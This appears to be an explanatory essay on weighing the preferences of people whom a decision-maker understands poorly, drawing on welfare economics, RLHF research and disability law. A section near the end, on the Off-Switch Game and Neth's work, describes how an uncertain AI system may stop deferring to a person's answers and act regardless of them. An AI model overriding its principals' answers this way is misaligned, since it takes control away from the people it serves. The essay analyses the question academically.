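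| | Everyone | Worst-off tenth, lower bound (α = 0) | Worst-off tenth, midpoint (α = 0.5) | Worst-off tenth, upper bound (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "Don't know" | 26% | 65% | 32% | 20% |
| Average monthly income | €1,798 | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |
| Average health score out of 100 | 71 | 57 | 58 | 59 |

Of the people in the bottom tenth under the lower-bound rule, only 42% stay there under the upper-bound rule, and 11% move to the top tenth. The choice of α also changes measured inequality. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 100, is 39.8 with lower bounds and 34.6 with upper bounds.

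The newcomers lost nearly all their influence because the board was uncertain about them. Under the lower-bound rule, uncertainty instead gives people a claim to be helped first. Because the bottom tenth has a fixed size, they displace people whom the government knows to be badly off. Suppose Carla's equivalent income is exactly €900, David's could be anything from €400 to €1,800, and the government can afford one grant. If α is 0, David counts as having €400 and gets the grant. If α is above 0.36, he counts as having more than €900, so Carla gets it.

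But the lower-bound rule only gives David priority. This helps him when the government is handing out money, but the government still wouldn't know whether he wanted a lift or insulation, so his preference wouldn't influence which one it chose.

The 42% displacement is also less severe than it sounds. Everyone who leaves the bottom tenth when the lower-bound rule replaces the upper-bound rule moves only to the second-lowest tenth, so a programme for the poorest fifth would still reach them. The people who take their place have an average health score of 57, against 71 for all respondents, so many of them have a real disadvantage but can't say how much income would make up for it.

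The survey's design makes some intervals wider than people's actual uncertainty. Someone who earns €1,800 and answers "Don't know" in the first round gets an interval from zero to €1,800. They may be quite sure that they prefer their present life to being healthy with €50 a month, but they are not asked. About 5% of respondents gave this answer in the first round, enough to make up half of the bottom tenth under the lower-bound rule. Slides by Danan list both a person's uncertainty about their own tastes and a planner's limited knowledge of those tastes as sources of incomplete preferences. The Hurwicz formula does not distinguish between the two, although further questions could remove only the planner's ignorance.

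An aggregator that uses lower bounds also discourages people from answering. A definite answer never reduces a person's lower bound, so it can lower their priority but never raise it. Burone and Decancq warn that people who understood this might claim not to know. They suggest giving priority to people who count as badly off at both bounds, or settling on a range for α, such as 0.25 to 0.5. The choice of α doesn't affect the order of about 88% of pairs of respondents.

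Caution about people's beliefs, rather than their preferences, can reduce the influence of those who are unsure. In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) studies a planner who adds up people's utilities but worries that their beliefs about the world are mistaken. Each person considers a set of probability distributions possible, and the planner gives more weight to people with smaller sets. In one of the main results, the planner adopts a single person's belief and disregards everyone else's. Someone with vague beliefs therefore loses influence over the shared forecast, much as the less accurate surveyor did. Under the lower-bound rule, by contrast, someone with vague preferences gains priority.

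### Pessimistic learning from unequal data

Developers often have to train a system on a fixed set of answers and can't ask for more. A system that picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick options it has overestimated. Pessimistic methods instead pick the option with the highest lower estimate. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) explains why this limits losses. Suppose the best option is really worth 10 and its lower estimate is 8. The system will pick another option only if that option's lower estimate is at least 8. The other option's true value is then also at least 8, so the loss is at most 2.

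For a single reward with normally distributed uncertainty, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends using the average minus a multiple of the variance. We can apply the same formula to total welfare in the three-option example, where the unknown person's utility has a variance of 1 under A and B and 0 under C. If the aggregator subtracts more than 0.2 times the variance, it picks C. If C isn't available, it subtracts the same amount from A and B, so the known person's preference decides between them. Like maximin, this rule favours options whose effects are certain and gives the unknown person no say between the others.

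Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, develop pessimistic methods for several parties, each a person or a group. They calculate which preferences are consistent with each party's answers, then score a policy by the welfare it would produce under the least favourable combination of those preferences. This works whether welfare is measured by the average of the parties' utilities, their Nash product or the utility of the worst-off party. When the parties have given different numbers of answers, the guarantees depend on the smallest number, so one party with few answers weakens the guarantee for all of them.

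Another version of the method works directly with choices between pairs of options. For each pair, A and B, it calculates every party's margin, which is the share of the party's comparisons that A won minus the share that B won. It counts the margin as zero for a party with no comparisons, then averages the margins with equal weights. Next, it subtracts a penalty from each option's margin over the other. The penalty depends on the party with the fewest comparisons. Finally, the method chooses the mixture of options that does best against its strongest rival.

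Suppose there are two parties and two options, and the first party has picked A every time in a long record. With an allowed failure probability of 5%, the formulas give these results:

| Second party's answers | Average margin for A | Penalty | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.6 | 57% |
| One, for A | 1 | 3.6 | 64% |
| One, for B | 0 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 100, evenly split | 0.5 | 0.36 | 100% |

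A party with no answers adds nothing to the average margin, but its lack of answers makes the penalty so large that the decision is close to a coin toss. The rule chooses A 57% of the time instead of always, and B the other 43%. That helps the party if it wants B and hurts it if it wants A. If it is equally likely to want either, it gains nothing on average, and the first party loses most of its advantage.

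One answer from the second party counts as much in the average as the first party's entire record, because the method doesn't shrink it. The erratic choosers' single answers, by contrast, hardly counted. The large penalty still keeps the result close to random.

Developers can also guarantee a group a minimum reward. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), a system learns from a target population and a protected group, and maximizes the target population's reward while keeping the protected group's reward above a floor. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, somebody has to set the floor separately. Zhong and colleagues handle a similar difficulty by adding the same constant to every party's reward, and they note that a different constant may change which policy is best.

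A rule that puts the worst-off group first can still serve it badly if the system has learned little about what that group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group and trains a language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group. In one experiment, the language model wrote film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared somewhat about length but mostly wanted positive ones.

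| Minority's share of the population | Minority's score with separate reward models | Minority's score with a shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |

Using the groups' true preferences instead of estimates gave the minority a score of 0.808. Smaller minorities scored further below this, although the objective was the same in every row. The second column of scores comes from the researchers' own method, which uses everyone's answers to learn patterns common to both groups and then estimates how much each group cares about them.

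Mukherjee and colleagues also describe a pessimistic version of their method. It subtracts an amount that depends on the whole dataset and is the same for every group, so it doesn't change which group counts as worst off. With separate reward models, the margin of error depends on how many answers each group gave. Subtracting it would make a small group more likely to count as worst off, as in the Dutch survey, but the system would still have a poor model of what that group wanted.

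Borrowing from other groups doesn't always help either. In a second experiment, the majority wanted short solutions to school math problems and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The shared component raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288 when the minority made up 5% of the population, but lowered it from 0.296 to 0.270 when the minority made up 20%.

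## Asking more questions, or letting the person decide

The rules so far use only the evidence the aggregator already has. But an aggregator that wants the highest total welfare also has a reason to collect more. If the board suspects that all three newcomers want the lift, it can send them another form before it spends the money.

The value of information is the expected welfare of the best choice after an answer arrives, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected welfare of the best choice now. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sketches the standard theorem, which I. J. Good proved in 1967, that this value is never negative. The theorem assumes that getting the answer does not itself reduce welfare, and that the aggregator maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The result holds because such an aggregator changes its choice only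 when it expects the new one to be better.

However, asking more questions can have no value. The long-standing households contribute −7.2 to the board's sum. If each newcomer ticks the lift a second time, the newcomers together contribute +4.6, and after a third tick each, they contribute +6.5. The sum still favours insulation in both cases, so asking each newcomer one or two more questions is worth nothing. Three more questions each could change the decision, but only if all nine answers favour the lift. The chance of that is 0.4%, so the nine questions are worth about 0.003.

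Learning for certain what the newcomers want would be worth 1.04, because there is a 22% chance that all three want the lift, and the board would then gain 4.8 by building it. So a long survey might well be worth sending, but a board that judges each question on its own will never ask the newcomers anything.

### People nobody asked and people who are hard to read

When answers come in degrees, every answer has some value. If a person has already given n answers, one more raises their reliability by about

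r × (1 − r) / n

The group's total expected gain is √(2/π) × √R, where R is the sum of everyone's reliabilities, so the value of an answer is roughly proportional to how much it raises R. In each of two pairs of people, one person has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. In the first pair, both people's answers are equally noisy, but the aggregator has asked the less reliable person only one question. In the second pair, both people have answered nine questions, but the less reliable person's answers are noisier.

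| | Noise variance | Answers so far | Reliability | Rise from the next answer | Answers needed for r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, asked often | 9 | 81 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 81 |
| First pair, asked once | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 81 |
| Second pair, easy to read | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Second pair, hard to read | 81 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 729 |

In the first pair, the approximate formula implies that the next question is worth 81 times as much if it goes to the person who has been asked only once, though the exact ratio is 74. An aggregator that can ask 80 more questions should put them all to that person. Both people then have a reliability of 0.9 and gain 0.54 per decision, so the inequality disappears. The person who was already well understood has a reason to oppose the survey, because their own gain falls from 0.72 to 0.54.

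In the second pair, the next question is about equally valuable whichever person is asked. The best way to divide 80 more questions is to ask the easy person 8 and the hard person 72. Their reliabilities then rise to 0.94 and 0.5. Even with nine tenths of the added questions, the hard person gains only about half as much as the easy person, 0.33 compared with 0.63.

The difference becomes much larger if each question slightly reduces welfare. Suppose the reduction is 0.005 units, less than 1% of the average utility gap, and the answers inform a single decision. The aggregator asks the person in the first pair 14 more questions, which raises their expected gain from 0.08 to 0.40. It asks the hard-to-read person none, because the next answer would add only 0.004, so that person's expected gain stays at 0.08.

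The order of questions matters too. If the aggregator starts the second pair with no answers from anyone, it should ask the easy person its first eight questions. If the group has ten easy people, the first eighty questions go to them, and an aggregator that can ask fewer than eighty never reaches the hard person.

Asking more questions usually takes effort from the respondents too. *Query-Based Committee Selection* (2026) looks for ways to elect a committee with as little attention from voters as possible, and counts each question toward a limit. By that standard, answering 729 questions is a heavy burden for someone to bear to get the influence that another person gets by answering nine.

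### Choosing whom to ask

Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback have studied which people a system should ask when some are more reliable than others. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) models a system that is given each person's β and, for every question, picks the person whose answer should bring its beliefs closest to the truth.

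They found that asking a less reliable person is often better because, as in Shirali and colleagues' example, mistakes help to reveal the size of a gap. Under the choice formula, the information that one answer carries about the size of a gap is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better option:

| Size of the gap | Answer from a person with β = 1 | Answer from a person with β = 0.2 |
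|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0079 |

For small gaps, one careful answer gives as much information as 20 to 25 careless ones. At a gap of 5, a careless answer is slightly more informative, but this doesn't help an aggregator that has no idea which option is better. Barnett and colleagues found that the more reliable person is better to ask when the system's belief is symmetric around zero, as the board's was when it started with the newcomers. In their simulation of restaurant recommendations, the system first asked reliable people to learn the direction of a preference, then less reliable people to learn its size. It learned faster than a system that always asked the most reliable person.

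In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) add costs for asking and let the system decide when to ask as well as whom. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can consult three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The best conference depends on whether papers on applications are worth 8 or 6 to the student, when papers on benchmarks are worth 5. The most reliable professor prefers applications either way and the least reliable answers at random, so only the professor with a β of 0.01 can help the program tell which value is right. But that professor picks applications 50.75% of the time in one case and 50.25% in the other, and it would take roughly 40,000 answers to tell these apart with reasonable confidence. The advantage of noisy respondents is therefore largely theoretical in this example. Across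 20 simulated tasks, however, the program earned more when it chose which professor to ask than when the professor was chosen at random.

These methods assume that everybody consulted has the same utility function. Freedman and colleagues leave differing values out of scope, and Barnett and colleagues leave differing tastes in restaurants to future work. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) chooses the question and the respondent together and lets reliability vary by subject, but it too aims for the most precise estimate of one shared reward function. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) likewise measures success against a single true reward. The assumption is older than language models, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) finds that earlier work on imperfect annotators still assumed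 one correct label per item and treated disagreement as noise.

A board that used such a method would make the newcomers' position worse. When it knew little, it would send most of its forms to the households it already understood well and treat their answers as evidence of what everyone wanted. Surveyors can estimate a cost this way, but other households' answers can't replace a newcomer's own.

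In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) do treat understanding each person as a separate goal. An AI simulator predicts how each person would compare pairs of responses, and the developer can replace a fifth of the predictions with real answers. The method scores how accurately the resulting data represent each person, then chooses questions to maximize a welfare function of those scores. The function can put extra weight on people with low scores or on a group that the developer selects.

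In one of their collections of synthetic personas, the worst-represented tenth scored 77.1% with no real answers, 81.8% when the developer chose questions at random, and 87.5% when their method chose them. That version of the method maximized the average score. Giving extra weight to low scores raised the worst-represented tenth's score by at most 0.3 percentage points in any of their four main collections, so nearly all the benefit came from asking questions where the simulator was likely to be wrong.

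Ding and colleagues prove, however, that maximizing the average can leave a group below a minimum that the budget could have met. This can happen, for instance, when questions to another group always improve accuracy slightly more. Weighting the groups suitably solves this. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated data, where directing human annotation to where a model makes errors produced more precise estimates for a minority than spreading it evenly. The advantage was largest when the minority and the budget were small.

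However, Ding and colleagues assume that every answer reveals the person's true preference, even when that preference was hard to predict. The people whom the system represents worst, such as the person asked only once, therefore tend to be the ones whose answers give it the most information.

### Asking many people once, or watching what they do

An aggregator that serves a large population may not need to know much about any one person's preferences. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to find an option with nearly the highest total welfare, provided that the aggregator can choose the comparisons freely and sample enough people. This works because the aggregator can learn the average preference from all the answers together.

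This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' proof that anonymous answers can't rank options by average reward, because Ge and colleagues assume more. In their model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's known features, and everyone's weight vector has the same magnitude, which largely settles in advance how strongly people care. Even then, one comparison per person isn't enough to show how unequally an option would affect people, but two are. The approach relies on people with similar tastes standing in for one another, so it is little use to a board with five households.

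The board could also watch people instead of asking them, which suits people who are still working out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees a learner's choices but not how much the learner enjoyed them. Suppose the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by assuming that the learner's latest choice is their favourite, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better it is than the other options. If the learner follows the choice formula with a known β, and their own estimates converge on the truth quickly enough, the observer can learn these differences too. A utilitarian sum requires them, so the board would again depend on an assumption about β.

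### Why an uncertain aggregator may not defer

An aggregator that takes a person's answers into account might still not do what the person says, though some AI researchers have hoped that it would. In the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is designed to maximize a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person approve or reject it. If the person always answers correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring.

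Neth gives two reasons to doubt that real systems would defer. The first is that a system may not value learning, because the assumptions of Good's theorem may not hold. An aggregator that gives special weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because the evidence might be misleading, and one that uses a set of probabilities instead of a single distribution can also reject free information. The theorem can fail even for an ordinary expected-utility maximizer if it isn't certain it will update correctly, and exact updating is often too hard to compute. These exceptions matter because some rules meant to protect poorly understood people rely on caution or on sets of probabilities. In the earlier example where maximin picked the compromise, seven answers in a row couldn't change the choice, so an aggregator using maximin had no reason to ask for them.

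The other reason is that a system may not expect to learn the person's real preferences. People lie, deceive themselves and are misheard. In Neth's example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and asking raises it to 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected utility.

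The threshold depends heavily on what Rob believes beforehand. The same calculation gives these figures for other ranges:

| Rob's range for Alice's utility | Expected utility of booking without asking | Expected utility of deferring to error-free answers | Error rate at which Rob stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

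With a symmetric prior, Rob defers to any answer that is more accurate than a coin toss. People with noisy answers therefore lose control over their own affairs only when the aggregator's prior already favours one option. The board that relied on its old surveys had such a prior. After a newcomer ticked the box for the lift, the board still put the chance that the newcomer wanted one at 27%, so it would have overruled that household even if the decision had affected nobody else.

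Neth also distinguishes a robot that defers, which must carry out Alice's answer, from one that only learns, which can hear her answer and still choose any action. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said, so her answer has no value to him. An aggregator can therefore consult people at length and satisfy every condition of Good's theorem without letting their answers affect its decision.

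Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the Off-Switch Game was meant to keep people safe without anyone having to specify their preferences correctly in advance, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

### Handing over the decision

A person can also make the decision themselves. This works best when the choice affects nobody else, such as the colour of a household's own front door. Suppose the aggregator's evidence about the household has a reliability of 0.1. The household then gains at most 0.25 on average if the aggregator picks the colour, compared with 0.80 if the household knows what it wants and picks for itself.

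That improvement depends on where the noise comes from. If the household knows what it prefers but the form was badly designed, letting the household decide avoids the errors the form introduces. If the household makes mistakes when it chooses, it will also make them when it decides about the front door. When it errs as often as the aggregator's best guess does, it gains 0.25 whoever decides. An aggregator with a long record of the household's noisy choices may decide better than the household would by making one more noisy choice.

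Letting one household decide about the lift is harder because the decision affects everyone, but households that face many shared decisions could take turns making them. The table compares taking turns with maximizing expected welfare, again assuming independent preferences.

| | Pair: r = 0.9 and r = 0.1 | Pair: total | Ten people: r = 0.9 and each of nine with r = 0.1 | Ten people: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
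| Aggregator maximizes expected welfare | 0.72 and 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.54 and 0.06 | 1.07 |
| Taking turns, everyone knows their own gap | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Taking turns, people err as often as the aggregator's best guesses | 0.38 and 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 and 0.03 | 0.30 |

For the pair, taking turns removes the inequality without reducing total welfare, which none of the rules for rescaling influence could do. This is possible because people know things about their own preferences that the aggregator doesn't. The result depends on the group being small, however. With ten people, each person decides only a tenth of the time, and total welfare falls by a quarter. The well-understood person loses 0.46, while each of the other nine gains only 0.02. If people are unreliable even about their own preferences, taking turns is no better than the lottery over best guesses.

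Some decisions are also too important to settle by taking turns. A household that gets its way about the lift may not care much about choosing next year's flower beds.

### People who need help to choose

Dementia, brain injuries and some other disabilities can leave a person unable to make decisions without help. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets the article as requiring states to give people whatever support they need to make their own decisions, instead of letting someone else decide for them.

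The committee recognizes that it is not always possible to determine exactly what a person wants (UN News, 2014). If significant efforts to find out have failed, whoever decides should follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences, not what others regard as the person's best interests.

Plain language, more time or a trusted friend can help the hard-to-read person, for whom asking more questions works worst. If such support cut the person's typical error to a third of its size, nine answers would give a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and reaching 0.9 would take 81 answers instead of 729.

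The "best interpretation" standard applies after support has failed. It is based on evidence about the particular person, such as their earlier choices and the accounts of people who know them. A judgement about best interests tends to rely instead on what is good for people in a similar condition, much as the board relied on population averages.

The standard can still conflict with maximizing expected welfare. Suppose a man can't say whether he wants to go home from hospital or move to a care home, and his family's accounts make it 60% likely that he wants to go home. If he does, going home is better for him by 1, and if he doesn't, it is worse by 4. Going home therefore has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so an aggregator maximizing expected welfare would choose the care home. But he goes home if the best interpretation is taken to be the most probable one. As in a vote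 based on best guesses, the most likely preference then gets full weight, regardless of what happens if it is wrong.

It isn't clear that the committee meant this. The legal scholar Paul Skowron objects that the committee gave little guidance on what makes an interpretation the best, and that readers sometimes take "best" to mean "true". He argues that this reading is mistaken because interpreting people helps to change them, including their will and preferences, in ways that can be supportive or abusive. Such changes are also a problem for the value of information, because Good's theorem assumes that learning doesn't change the person's utilities. Neth notes that a robot's proposal might change what Alice wants.

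The standard also gives little guidance when there is almost nothing to interpret, as with an unconscious stranger. The Australian Law Reform Commission proposes that a representative should first try to work out what the person would probably want and, if that is impossible, base the decision on the person's human rights. Relying on rights avoids inventing a preference, but the choice then doesn't depend on anything particular to the person.

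Governments have been slow to follow the committee. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses a functional test of whether a person can make a decision, and a best-interests standard if they can't. The committee rejects the test and wants to abolish all substitute decision-making. Donnelly describes how far apart the two approaches are in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*. In 2025 the committee was still criticizing Finland for the large number of disabled people under guardianship, according to a collection of its findings by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

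These rules are mainly about a person's decisions over their own life. If a tenant in the co-operative has dementia, a friend who knows her well can help her fill in the board's form, which will make her answers more reliable. But the board still has to weigh her preference against her neighbours', and a best interpretation of what she wants doesn't establish how much she wants it.
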